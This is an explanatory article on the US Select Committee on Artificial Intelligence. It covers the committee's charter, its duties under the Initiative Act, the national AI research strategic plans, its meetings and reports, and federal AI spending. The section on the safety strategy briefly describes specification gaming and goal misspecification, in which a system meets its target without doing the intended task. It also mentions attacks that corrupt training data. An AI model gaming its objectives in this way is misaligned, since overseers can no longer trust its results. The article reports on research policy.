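# The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the US National Science and Technology Council

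## What the committee is and where its authority comes from

The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence is a group of senior US officials that coordinates federal research and development in artificial intelligence (AI). It is part of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), and the White House announced its creation in May 2018. Its members run research agencies or serve as under secretaries in large departments. Much of the committee's work is planning, and it issued the 2019 and 2023 updates of the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which sets out the government's research priorities. Since January 2021 it has also had duties under a statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (the Initiative Act).

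The NSTC is the cabinet-level council through which presidents coordinate science policy across federal agencies. President Bill Clinton created it by executive order on 23 November 1993. The President formally chairs it, and its members include the Vice President, cabinet secretaries and heads of science agencies. In practice, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the President on science, oversees the council's work, according to the White House's archived page about the council. The council has no appropriation of its own, so agencies provide it with people and money. Its committees, subcommittees and working groups carry out the work.

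Agencies also use the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) to coordinate their computing research and report their spending on it by subject. The Select Committee relies on a NITRD working group for drafting and for spending figures.

### The summit of May 2018

Michael Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the President for technology policy and acting head of OSTP, announced the Select Committee on 10 May 2018 at a White House summit on AI and American industry. He said it would "align interagency R&D priorities" and improve the planning of federal AI investments. More than 100 officials, academics and executives attended the summit. Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all sent representatives, according to a records request the Electronic Privacy Information Center made a month later (EPIC, 2018).

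The official reason for creating the committee was that agencies already spent billions of dollars a year on AI and needed to coordinate more to get a better return, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). Reporters emphasized foreign competition. AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust* (2018) presented the committee as a response to calls for a formal US strategy while China and other countries put billions into research, and FedScoop's *White House announces creation of Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* opened by warning China to watch out. The timing fits that explanation. Canada had proposed a national AI strategy in March 2017, and China followed in July. By early 2019, 18 countries had followed Canada in announcing strategies, according to MuckRock's *The Trump administration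 orders government to speed up its use of AI*.

The charter, however, names no foreign country. It comes closest in its aim of "continued U.S. leadership in this field". It is fair to infer that the White House acted when it did because of competition with China, but the committee's functions reflect little of this and mostly concern how American agencies deal with one another.

Sources give different founding dates for the committee. EPIC dates the charter to 9 May 2018, the day before the summit. Archived White House pages date the committee's creation to June 2018, when it first met.

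### The charter

The National Science and Technology Council gave the committee a three-page charter. Its purpose is to advise and assist the council so as to "improve the overall effectiveness and productivity" of federal AI research. The scope is wide and takes in robotics, computer vision, biometric identification and language processing, among other things. Five functions follow:

1. Help agencies plan, coordinate and communicate about AI research.
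2. Work out priorities that cut across agencies, including research critical to national security, and recommend options for the administration's own research priorities.
3. Encourage agencies' AI programs, including partnerships with universities and companies, that help competitiveness, growth and jobs.
4. Look for ways to improve federal datasets for AI, and to open federal data and computing power to outside researchers where the law allows.
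5. Coordinate with other NSTC committees and help documents from interagency groups through the council's clearance process.

The fifth gives the committee a role in what is published under the council's name, and published plans turned out to be the committee's main product.

The charter gives the committee ten seats. Six go to the holders of particular agency posts, half of them in defense or intelligence. Three of the six are the under secretaries for standards and technology at Commerce, for research and engineering at Defense, and for science at Energy. The other three are the directors of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at universities; the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm; and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The remaining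 four seats are for White House bodies: the National Security Council, OSTP, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and OMB's Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer. The departments of health, agriculture and transportation sent officials to the summit but were not given seats in the charter, although the co-chairs could add agencies at their discretion.

OSTP, NSF and DARPA share the chair. The first holders were Kratsios, NSF director France Córdova and DARPA director Steven Walker, who also signed the charter. (Nextgov's *White House Announces Select Committee of Federal AI Experts* listed Peter Highnam as DARPA's director. Highnam did become a co-chair, but later.)

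The charter gives the committee no budget and no power to give orders to agencies, so an agency head could ignore its advice without violating the charter. It describes the committee's five functions using the verbs "facilitate", "identify", "advise", "recommend", "encourage" and "coordinate". A closing sentence lets the committee take whatever actions are "necessary or appropriate", but only to carry out those functions. The committee also has no authority over companies. Kratsios had promised this at the summit, saying that in the private sector "we will not dictate what is researched and developed." Private groups could offer the committee ad hoc advice, within the federal law on advisory committees, but they could not be members, which soon drew complaints.

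The committee's practical influence came from the rank of its members. Several ran agencies with large research budgets and could act on what they had agreed. OMB, which assembles the President's budget request to Congress, was also represented. This makes the committee's own influence hard to trace, since an NSF director who moves money toward AI after a meeting might have done so anyway.

The charter also had an end date, 31 December 2020.

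### The subcommittee and the working group

Two lower bodies do most of the Select Committee's work, including drafting research plans, which agency heads do not do themselves. Press accounts of the first body's origin are misleading.

The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI (the MLAI Subcommittee) was already two years old when the Select Committee first met in June 2018, although Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* reported that members established it at that meeting. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence*, a public notice from June 2016, mentions the subcommittee as newly established. An October 2016 National Science and Technology Council report, written by the subcommittee, dates its charter to May 2016, and slides on the website of the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing group, give the charter's term as 6 May 2016 to 31 July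 2017. It is unclear whether the council renewed the charter or the group continued without a renewal, but OSTP's summary of the May 2018 summit refers to the "existing" subcommittee and describes it as a "community of practice" for federal AI researchers.

The June meeting changed the subcommittee's role. According to Defense One, it went from a forum where researchers exchanged information to the "operations and implementation arm" of the Select Committee, with deputies and assistant directors as members and leaders from OSTP, NSF, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Energy. Members may also have approved a new charter at the meeting, which would explain the report.

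According to NITRD, its interagency working group on AI research began in 2018 and has 32 participating agencies. The group takes on tasks from both the Select Committee and the MLAI Subcommittee, and it reports agencies' AI spending.

The Select Committee passed work down this chain at its second meeting, on 30 November 2018. Members discussed a summary of public comments on the 2016 strategic plan and ways to track how agencies carried out a new one. They then gave "tasking guidance" to the subcommittee and the working group. The working group was to draft both the new plan and the method for tracking it, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018).

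On paper, these bodies hardly form a chain. In the White House's list of NSTC bodies from late in President Trump's first term, the Select Committee is a special committee outside the six standing ones. The MLAI Subcommittee sits under the Committee on Technology, and the NITRD Subcommittee, the working group's parent, sits under the Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise. Shared members connected these bodies. Kratsios co-chaired both the Select Committee and the Committee on Technology, whose other two co-chairs, Walter Copan of NIST and Paul Dabbar of the Department of Energy, also sat on the Select Committee.

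### Executive Order 13859

Nine months after the summit the committee got its first assignments from the President. Executive Order 13859, which Donald Trump signed on 11 February 2019, launched a policy called the American AI Initiative and made the Select Committee the body that coordinates it. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Four tasks came with deadlines:

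| Task for the Select Committee | Partner | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend to the NSTC's education committee how to handle AI in education and workforce training | None | 12 May 2019 |
| Investigate what stops AI researchers from using federal data and models | OMB | 12 May 2019 |
| Help update the guidance for agencies' inventories of data and source code | OMB | 11 June 2019 |
| Report to the President on cloud computing for federally funded AI research | General Services Administration | 10 August 2019 |

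The committee also had to lend technical expertise to two other White House councils, one on federal technology and one on the workforce.

A less conspicuous clause went further than any of these by letting the co-chairs decide, without the rest of the committee, which agencies count as "implementing agencies". An agency on that list must pursue the order's six objectives, and if it funds research, its head must consider AI a research priority and budget an appropriate amount for it. The co-chairs could now bring an agency under a presidential order, where the charter had only allowed them to encourage it.

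The obligation was still weak, because each agency head judged what amount was appropriate. Agencies sent their spending plans through NITRD to the directors of OMB and OSTP, not to the committee, whose co-chairs received annual plans only on fellowships and training. The order assigned guidance on regulation to OMB, technical standards to NIST (which would consult the committee "as needed"), and the protection of American technology from foreign rivals to the national security adviser. Its final section leaves agencies' legal powers and OMB's budget role unchanged and makes the whole order subject to appropriations. The Associated Press (2019) reported on the day of the order that it had no funding details and that the administration's position was that money was up to Congress.

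### The Initiative Act

Congress gave coordination a basis in law with the Initiative Act, in force since 1 January 2021. *Coordination by Interagency Committee* (15 U.S.C. 9413) requires the OSTP director to "establish or designate" an Interagency Committee through the NSTC, so OSTP could create a new committee or use an existing one.

Whichever body OSTP chose would have to coordinate federal AI research, development and demonstration, along with education and workforce training. It would also have to produce a strategic plan within two years, by 1 January 2023, and update it at least every three years after that. The plan must set goals, priorities and metrics for "guiding and evaluating" what agencies do in seven areas:

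- choosing the research that needs federal leadership and investment
- long-term funding for interdisciplinary work
- research on ethics, law, safety, security, bias and other social questions
- datasets
- computing facilities
- education and training
- the network of AI research institutes

Metrics are the most demanding item because other parts of the Act depend on them. The Act also creates an outside panel, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, whose duties include reviewing whether the government has met its goals "according to the metrics" in the plan. Without usable metrics in the plan, the panel has no standard for that review.

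Each year the Interagency Committee must propose to OMB a coordinated budget for AI across the agencies, as part of the President's budget request, with a balance of funding sufficient to meet the goals. The law gives it no stronger role in funding than this. OMB settles the request, and Congress decides what to grant. The committee must also take account of advice from the outside panel, universities, states and industry.

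Finally, for each fiscal year starting with 2022, the Interagency Committee must send 15 congressional committees a summary of AI spending for that year and the one before. The report is due within 90 days after the President's budget request and must break down the spending for six departments and agencies: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Agriculture, Health and Human Services, and NSF. Section 9413 sets no penalty for missing this deadline or any other.

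The Act provides staff, which the 2018 charter did not. OSTP sets up a National AI Initiative Office, which gives the Interagency Committee technical and administrative support. The Act also bars anyone from using the Initiative to direct an intelligence operation or change the classification of intelligence information (*National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 15 U.S.C. 9411).

The charter provides for three permanent co-chairs, from OSTP, NSF and DARPA, but the Act provides for only two. One is the OSTP director, and the other is a representative of Commerce, NSF or Energy, whom the OSTP director picks and who changes every year. The Pentagon therefore loses its co-chair, and OSTP gains control over who fills the second position. The Act also requires the OSTP director to serve in person. At the end of Trump's first term, Kratsios held OSTP's place on the Select Committee as chief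 technology officer, while Kelvin Droegemeier was the director. A committee run under the charter's rule would need new terms to comply with the Act.

On the available evidence, OSTP designated the Select Committee as the senior interagency body that the Act refers to in January 2021, within days of the old charter's expiry. The main source is the White House statement that announced the Initiative Office that month, which came from OSTP, the office with the legal power to designate. According to the statement, the committee "is being expanded and made permanent" and will serve as that body. An archived White House web page, *AI for American Innovation*, puts the change in "early January 2021" and describes the role as already in effect. Both are announcements, and neither includes the exact day or the text of a formal designation.

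The web page also lists a charter for the committee but does not give its terms, so it does not show who joined in the expansion or how the new co-chair rule took effect. Its description of the committee's work includes two jobs that match the Act but were not in the 2018 charter: overseeing the annual coordinated AI budget and helping to coordinate the research institutes.

The committee's "permanent" status is also limited, because its statutory duties depend on the Initiative, which ends on 1 January 2031 unless Congress extends it. Congress has begun to consider an extension. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee paper for a January 2026 hearing, mentions future legislation to reauthorize the Act. The only witness it lists is Kratsios, who was by then the director of OSTP and therefore a co-chair of the Interagency Committee under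 the Act.

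## What the strategic plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023 say

The strategic plan is older than the Select Committee. The National Science and Technology Council published the first edition, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), in October 2016, while Barack Obama was president. (FedScoop's *White House seeks input to revise national AI research and development plan* credits it to the first Trump administration, which took office three months later.) The Council also published the committee's two updates, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) in June 2019 and *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) in May 2023.

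The strategic plan's headings barely changed under three presidents. The 2023 edition has nine strategies, including all seven from 2016. The research described under those headings changed much more, mostly in the 2023 edition.

### How an edition is made

The 2016 edition took four months. On 15 June 2016 the MLAI Subcommittee, formed six weeks earlier, told the NITRD Subcommittee to write a plan. NITRD set up a task force under Lynne Parker of NSF and Jason Matheny, the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. The task force was told to concentrate on research that companies were unlikely to pay for. The National Science and Technology Council justified this with the standard public-goods argument that companies underinvest in research when the benefits go to everyone.

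The Select Committee's updates begin with a request for information, a public notice inviting anyone to comment. For the 2019 edition, NITRD's coordination office published the request in September 2018 on the committee's behalf and received nearly 50 responses. Agencies reviewed the old plan separately. The AI working group drafted the new text, and it reviewed the comments together with the MLAI Subcommittee and the Select Committee. Finally, the plan went through the council's clearance process, in which the committee also takes part. Michael Kratsios signed the cover letter on 21 June 2019, about ten months after the administration ordered the update.

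The next round was slower. OSTP asked for comments in February 2022, received more than 60 responses, and published the plan 15 months later. The 2023 plan names its 27 writers, including all three co-chairs of the AI working group. Ten came from NIST and only one from the Department of Defense, although defense and intelligence were heavily represented in the committee's original membership. Faisal D'Souza of NITRD's coordination office provided some continuity. He was technical coordinator of the 2016 task force, helped write the 2023 edition, and was the contact for the 2025 request for comments on replacing it.

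The list of officials at the front of the 2023 plan also reflects the Initiative Act's rule on co-chairs. OSTP director Arati Prabhakar was chair, with "rotating co-chairs" from Commerce, NSF and Energy and none from DARPA.

### From seven strategies to nine

The table compares the emphasis of each strategy in its 2016 and 2023 versions.

| Strategy | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term research | Data analysis, perception, robots, hardware, "human-like" AI | Adds generative AI, training methods that protect privacy, and environmental costs |
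| 2. Human-AI collaboration | Interfaces, language processing, tools that extend human abilities | People and AI working as teams, trust, human oversight |
| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | Fair algorithms, machines that reason about ethics | Bias, equity, governance, effects on society |
| 4. Safety and security | Explanation, verification, defense against attack, long-term safety | Testing large systems, defense against attack, a short passage on long-term risk |
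| 5. Shared data and testing environments | Datasets, open-source software | Adds shared computing power |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Standards, benchmarks, testbeds | Adds auditing and monitoring |
| 7. Research workforce | Studies of supply and demand | Ten topics, from school lessons to foreign talent |
| 8. Public-private partnerships | Not included (added in 2019) | Joint work with companies, universities and civil society |
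| 9. International collaboration | Not included | Joint research and common standards with other countries |

The committee added the eighth strategy because many people who commented in 2018 wanted the government to work more closely with companies, whose own AI research was growing fast. In 2016 the task force had mainly looked for research that companies would not do, and in 2019 the committee also looked for work that agencies and companies could do together.

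The 2023 plan gave international collaboration its own heading, as the ninth strategy, but kept two ideas from the 2019 plan. The 2019 plan included international allies among the partners in its eighth strategy and mentioned protecting American research from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The ninth strategy in the 2023 plan encourages joint research with countries that share American values, and it also discusses working with allies to keep advanced AI tools away from adversaries.

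The two updates differ most in how they treat the 2016 text. The 2019 update reprints all seven strategies almost unchanged and adds new material in shaded boxes above the old text, with a warning that some of the older details might be out of date. The 2023 update rewrites the chapters. Its first strategy now covers foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and then adapt to many uses. It gives GPT-4 as an example and calls for research to reduce fabricated and biased output.

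The 2023 plan substantially rewrites the ethics strategy. The 2016 plan discussed a design with two AI systems, one that acts and another that judges whether each action is legal and ethical. The 2023 plan drops this design and focuses on human institutions, suggesting, for example, that review boards could steer researchers away from questions that carry risks of harm and no clear benefit. In its discussion of human-AI collaboration, it also warns that a "human in the loop" does not reliably catch errors and can make a system seem safer or fairer than it is.

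The 2016 task force ended its plan with two recommendations. One was for NITRD to study the AI research workforce, since no official data existed. Seven years later, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that "much work remains" even to define who belongs to the AI workforce.

The task force also wanted agencies to develop an "implementation framework" that would account for each agency's mission and budget and might lead to new funding programs. As part of this, it suggested that NITRD consider forming an AI working group. NITRD did so in 2018, one of the clearest cases of the government acting on the plan. But the 2019 plan presents the Select Committee, the MLAI Subcommittee and the working group as the framework itself. Those bodies could have produced the framework the task force described, but setting them up was only a first step toward it.

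### The safety and security strategy

The fourth strategy, "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems", has kept its title in all three editions, but the text under it has changed a lot, which makes the strategy a good test of the plan.

In its 2016 strategic plan, the National Science and Technology Council gave four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. The systems work in environments too complex to test exhaustively. Systems that keep learning after release may behave in ways that are hard to predict. Programmers may fail to translate what they want into instructions, so the system pursues a goal they did not intend, a problem the Council called "goal misspecification". Finally, people respond to AI systems in different ways, which affects how safe the systems are.

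Five areas of research follow. The first four are explaining AI decisions, building trust, checking that systems meet their specifications and users' needs, and defending them against attack. The fifth has the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". Value alignment means making an AI system's goals match those of the people it serves. The passage is one paragraph long and concerns systems that might one day rewrite their own software in substantial ways, which the plan calls "recursive self-improvement". It asks for research on four things:

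- systems that monitor themselves for behavior that departs from their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- value frameworks that provably survive when a system modifies itself

This list is specific for a government plan of its time, and a researcher could write a grant proposal on any of the four items. A footnote cites technical work on the subject, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. The strategy itself does not use the word "existential".

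The 2019 edition reprints the long-term passage word for word. The new box above it is mostly about attacks on machine learning. It explains that attackers can use misleading inputs to make a system do the wrong thing, corrupt its training data so that it learns the wrong thing, or make it reveal private information about its training data. The National Science and Technology Council admitted that technical solutions "remain elusive". The box calls for methods for the safe "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" that keep pace with more capable systems, but it adds nothing on self-modification or value alignment.

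The 2023 writers replaced all of this with two sections, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI". They define safety as preventing a system from producing new harm and security as monitoring its integrity. Their central question is how much testing is enough before anyone deploys a system that is unpredictable or that nobody can fully explain. The research they want includes:

- mathematical methods for proving that software stays within set limits
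- tests for large systems made up of many AI and ordinary components
- wider access to large models, so that researchers outside the biggest companies can study them
- red teaming, in which trusted people attack a system to find its weaknesses
- protection for the small number of software tools on which most AI development depends

The long-term passage is now one short paragraph. It starts with "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through "self-modifying AI or other means". It then describes the risk that society could come to depend on AI so deeply that failures cause large and unforeseeable damage, and the risk of "specification gaming", in which a system meets its numerical target without doing the task its designers had in mind. It ends by describing these risks as hard to quantify and in need of more research.

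The later edition therefore describes a graver danger but gives researchers less guidance. None of the four research topics from 2016 remains in the strategy, and value alignment appears only in the security section, which mentions the need for "appropriate metrics for goal alignment". The ethics strategy discusses "values-aligned" systems, but that passage covers values such as privacy, fairness and accountability, not whether a very capable system would keep to its designers' goals. Listing specification gaming as a long-term risk is also odd, because the 2016 plan treated the closely related problem of goal misspecification as an ordinary engineering difficulty.

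The first strategy in the 2023 edition encourages research toward general-purpose AI, while the fourth warns of existential risk from AGI. The plan does not discuss how progress toward general-purpose AI should depend on progress in reducing that risk.

None of the three versions of the safety strategy assigns its research to an agency, proposes a sum of money, sets a date or gives a measure of success. The 2019 version comes closest to naming the agencies responsible, in a sidebar on recent work that lists two AI security programs the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity announced in December 2018 and one DARPA announced in February 2019. The agencies announced all three before the plan came out, so the programs are not evidence that it changed anything. Kratsios wrote in the cover letter that the plan "does not define specific research agendas for Federal agency investments".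 Its purpose was to set expectations for federal AI research as a whole.

### Goals, priorities and metrics

The 2023 edition was the first that the Initiative Act required to contain goals, priorities and metrics. It missed the Act's January deadline by at least four months.

The plan's goals give a direction but no defined end point. The safety goal, for example, is to "advance knowledge" of how to design trustworthy systems, and the text gives no way to tell when an agency has reached it.

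The priorities are very broad. The nine strategies contain 47 topics, and the strategies are not ranked. The National Science and Technology Council did write that research on assurance and trust was "of particular importance", but an agency that could fund only a few topics would get little help in choosing them.

The metrics take up less than a page at the end. The writers call them "proposed" and "an initial set", and they planned to use them in progress reports every three years. There are seven main measures:

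- spending on AI research
- spending on AI education and workforce development, including the number of scholarships, fellowships and traineeships
- the number of programs that involve more than one agency, including those with partners outside government
- spending on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed service that would give researchers shared computing power and data
- the number and diversity of the NAIRR's users
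- the number of datasets available through the NAIRR
- the number of federally supported AI testbeds in a NITRD inventory

The plan's seven measures barely meet the law's requirement for metrics, since none has a starting value, a target or a date. Three of them depend on the NAIRR, which the same plan describes as a "concept". Of the areas the law requires to be measured, the list covers computing, datasets and education fairly well, but it has nothing specific to research on ethics and safety or to the network of AI research institutes.

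Counting money and programs is reasonable because basic research can take decades to pay off, as the 2019 plan says, and a three-year report could not measure most of its results. But that does not explain why safety has no measure at all, since agencies could have reported how much of their AI spending went to safety research, or how many projects addressed each problem in the fourth strategy. Under the existing metrics, a doubling of total AI spending would count as progress even if safety research shrank.

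### The attempt to replace the 2023 plan

President Trump's second administration soon set out to replace the plan. On 29 April 2025 NITRD's coordination office published the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2025). The notice asked how the "previous administration's" plan could be "rewritten" to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI, and gave the public until 29 May to answer. Officials would also consider the comments already received on a broader AI Action Plan, which FedScoop put at more than 10,000.

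The new plan was to cover the next three to five years and, like the 2016 edition, concentrate on research that industry was unlikely to do. The notice lists possible subjects, including hardware and designs "beyond deep learning", AI for scientific discovery, AI agents and robots, national security, and "standards, security and reliability". Unlike the 2023 strategies, the notice does not use the words "safety" or "ethics" or list international collaboration, though the subjects it lists were only examples.

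The notice also does not mention the Select Committee. The coordination office asked for comments on the committee's behalf in 2018, but on OSTP's behalf in 2025. The public record of how the new plan began therefore shows no role for the Select Committee, though it may still have taken part, since OSTP's director also co-chairs the Interagency Committee under the Act.

According to the National Science Foundation notice, the new plan would follow the AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025. The Action Plan made OSTP responsible for publishing the new strategic plan and set some of its priorities. These included basic research that could lead to new kinds of AI, as well as progress in interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its output), control and robustness.

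Under the Act's three-year rule, an update to the May 2023 plan was due by May 2026, but OSTP had apparently not published one by then. The evidence for this is indirect. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the government's annual report on federal computing research, came out that month. Its description of AI research cites the Action Plan as the source of its priorities and mentions no new strategic plan. It is unclear whether a new plan appeared between May and December 2026.

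The NITRD report is a useful guide to what the administration wanted from AI research, and it keeps much of the old plan's structure. Its six areas of focus correspond closely to the old strategies on long-term research, human-AI collaboration, security, data, standards and partnerships, and the partnerships area now includes international work. Workforce training has a separate section. Ethics is the only strategy with no counterpart, though the section on human-AI collaboration mentions protecting "free speech and American values".

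"Safety and security" has become "security and resilience", and the word "safety" does not appear in the AI section. Existential risk, AGI and specification gaming no longer appear either. Yet the National Science and Technology Council lists research on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" first among its security priorities. Controllability and steerability concern whether people can keep a system within limits and direct what it does. The 2023 safety strategy mentions interpretability only as a quality developers may have to trade against accuracy, and does not list control as a research subject.

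On this point the 2026 text is closer to the 2016 plan, which called for ways to confine AI systems and check that they kept to their designers' goals. But the 2026 priority is a single phrase in a passage otherwise about cyberattacks and adversaries. The report gives no research questions for it and does not say which agencies will do the work or how much of the AI budget will pay for it.

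## What the records of meetings, reports and spending show

The committee left little public record apart from the strategic plans. OSTP described two meetings, both in 2018, and the committee wrote a report on cloud computing in 2020. The MLAI Subcommittee and the AI working group later compiled progress reports. Agencies have reported their AI spending since the 2020 budget.

### The two meetings of 2018

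The three co-chairs led the first meeting, in June 2018. Defense One listed four other members: Walter Copan of NIST; Paul Dabbar of the Department of Energy; Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; and Jason Matheny, who had helped lead the 2016 planning task force. The committee reviewed work already under way, including Energy's new Summit supercomputer, the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and a research partnership between DARPA and NSF. It also worked on policies to give AI research priority, open federal data and computers to researchers, and train more researchers, according to the official summary, which does not describe the policies.

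The clearest decisions were organizational, namely the MLAI Subcommittee's new role and the new NITRD working group. Jim Kurose of OSTP, Erwin Gianchandani of NSF, Charles Romine of NIST and Stephen Binkley of the Department of Energy took charge of the subcommittee. Gianchandani and Binkley were still co-chairs in July 2022, under a different president, so the subcommittee had more continuity than the committee above it.

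At the second meeting, on 30 November 2018, officials again presented their agencies' programs. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) lists five recent announcements, including DARPA's AI Next campaign, an NSF program to give researchers access to commercial cloud computing, and Department of Transportation guidance on automated vehicles. Because agencies had announced all five before the meeting, the list is good evidence that officials exchanged information, but not that the committee directed any of the work.

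Members also discussed how to track what agencies did with the next strategic plan. Public accounts of meetings seem to end with that meeting, though the committee kept approving documents and may well have kept meeting.

### The cloud computing report

Executive Order 13859 gave the committee until August 2019 to report to the President on cloud computing for AI research. The committee finished the report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020), in November 2020, 15 months late. Machine learning needs a great deal of computing power. The committee wanted to make it easier for researchers to rent that power from commercial cloud companies, which they can do faster than a university can buy and install its own machines.

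It first recommended that agencies run pilot projects on commercial clouds and share what they learned, with the MLAI Subcommittee reporting to the committee every year. It also told the subcommittee to set up three task forces within 90 days to work on training researchers, how users prove their identity and sign in, and software that runs on any company's cloud.

These instructions were much more specific than anything in the strategic plans, because they named a responsible body and set deadlines. The committee also wanted the subcommittee to plan an evaluation of the government's investment, covering who used the computing power, what it saved compared with running machines locally, and what new research results it made possible. Unlike the metrics in the 2023 strategic plan, this evaluation would have measured results.

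Seven agencies and departments had already started most of the pilots. Overhead charges on grants affect whether it is cheaper for a university to rent computing or own it, but a statute prevented some agencies from changing those charges for cloud services. The committee could only suggest further discussion if the law became more flexible.

The subcommittee published a follow-up in July 2022, the National Science and Technology Council's *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing to Support Artificial Intelligence*. According to its introduction, the subcommittee acted on the recommendations by collecting lessons from early projects in 2021, and agencies met cloud companies three times with help from Internet2, a nonprofit that works on research computing. The introduction does not mention the three task forces, and it is unclear whether they ever met.

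Most of the figures in the follow-up show how large the programs were. A National Institutes of Health (NIH) program supported more than 2,700 institutions, and two commercial clouds held 36.4 petabytes of the agency's genetic data. The US Geological Survey came closer to reporting results. Its cloud program supported 29 uses of AI in about a year, and four went into regular service, including a system that identifies bat species from sound recordings.

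The National Science and Technology Council also acknowledged that some programs had too few staff or too little money, storage was expensive, and agencies lacked clear guidance on which services they could use. Identity checks were still causing bottlenecks 20 months after the committee had called for a task force on them.

NSF's cloud program appears in all three documents, as a recent announcement in November 2018, a pilot in the 2020 recommendations and, under the name CloudBank, an example of federal progress in 2022. NSF had started it two years before the committee recommended such pilots. The committee may have encouraged the program informally, since NSF's director was a co-chair, but the documents mainly show the committee endorsing and publicizing existing NSF work.

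### The progress reports

Two progress reports are the nearest thing to the tracking that members discussed in 2018. Both are mainly lists of programs.

The first report, the *2016–2019 Progress Report*, groups federal work under the eight strategies of the 2019 plan, then by sector and agency, according to NITRD's page on it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that it covers 23 agencies and calls its entries "highlights". Agencies had begun much of this work before the 2019 plan, so the report can show that the work fits the plan, but not that the plan caused it.

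The working group and the MLAI Subcommittee issued the second report, the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), in July 2024. Its main table lists 21 agencies and the nine strategies of the 2023 plan, with an X wherever an agency makes "some level of effort" on a strategy. Eleven agencies, including DARPA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, have an X for safety and security, but the table doesn't show how much safety research each one does.

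Some entries describe results. The Census Bureau, for example, built models that use satellite images to find changes in housing in a fraction of the time staff need. But many entries list an activity itself as progress, such as a workshop on attacks against AI systems or an exchange of information between patent offices. The list is not exhaustive and leaves out classified work.

The 2023 plan proposed seven measures for progress reports, including spending. The 2024 report has no section or table for these measures, and its only chart shows spending. The National Science and Technology Council nevertheless called the overall picture a "comprehensive response" to the 2023 plan. The report emphasizes work done after the plan but covers a period that starts three years before it, and readers cannot tell from a list of programs which ones agencies would have run without the plan.

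### How agencies count AI research

Agencies report AI research to NITRD in two parts. The first is core AI, which is research mainly about AI itself, such as general methods for machine vision. Agencies report it under the program component area for AI. The second is the AI-related share of research in other areas, such as robots, cybersecurity and data management.

The 2020 request for the Department of Energy's Office of Science, for instance, included $119.5 million for AI. Of this, $71 million was for core AI, $38.7 million for AI work under computing infrastructure, and $9.8 million for AI work under research on new computing systems. These figures come from Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019), which analyzed the first such count.

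The second part depends heavily on judgment, because each agency decides how much of a robotics or data program to call AI. NIH accounts for more than half of this part, and its figures appear to be estimates based on fixed percentages. Each year from 2024 to 2026, NIH counts about 40 percent of its data management research and about 24 percent of its computing infrastructure as AI. Its shares in the other nine areas also change little. If NIH calculates the figures this way, its reported AI spending rises and falls with its computing budget, even if no one has made a decision about AI.

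### The 2026 budget request

The latest figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's May 2026 report on federal computing research. They are in millions of dollars and are listed by fiscal year, which begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| | 2024 (actual) | 2025 (estimated) | 2026 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI work in other areas | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
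| Total | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

The President's 2026 request is about a third below the 2025 estimate. The 2025 figure includes $104.9 million in supplemental funding for core AI, and without that money the request is 31 percent lower.

NIH and NSF account for about two-thirds of the reduction. Funding for federal computing research as a whole also falls by a third, so AI overall does no better than the rest. Core AI falls by less, 22 percent. The difference is clearest at NSF, where core AI falls by 25 percent and other computing research by 70 percent.

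The National Science and Technology Council gave two explanations for the lower figures across computing research. One is that agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority fields, because researchers submit more good proposals than expected. The other is that agencies are looking for savings and matching their spending to national priorities.

Earlier figures partly support the first explanation, that spending usually exceeds requests. NITRD put the 2025 request for AI at $3,316.1 million, and the 2025 estimate is 26 percent higher. But the 2026 request is also 15 percent below the 2025 request, which the first explanation cannot account for. That part of the drop looks like a decision to ask for less. The May 2026 report mentions reducing duplication but does not identify any programs that duplicated each other.

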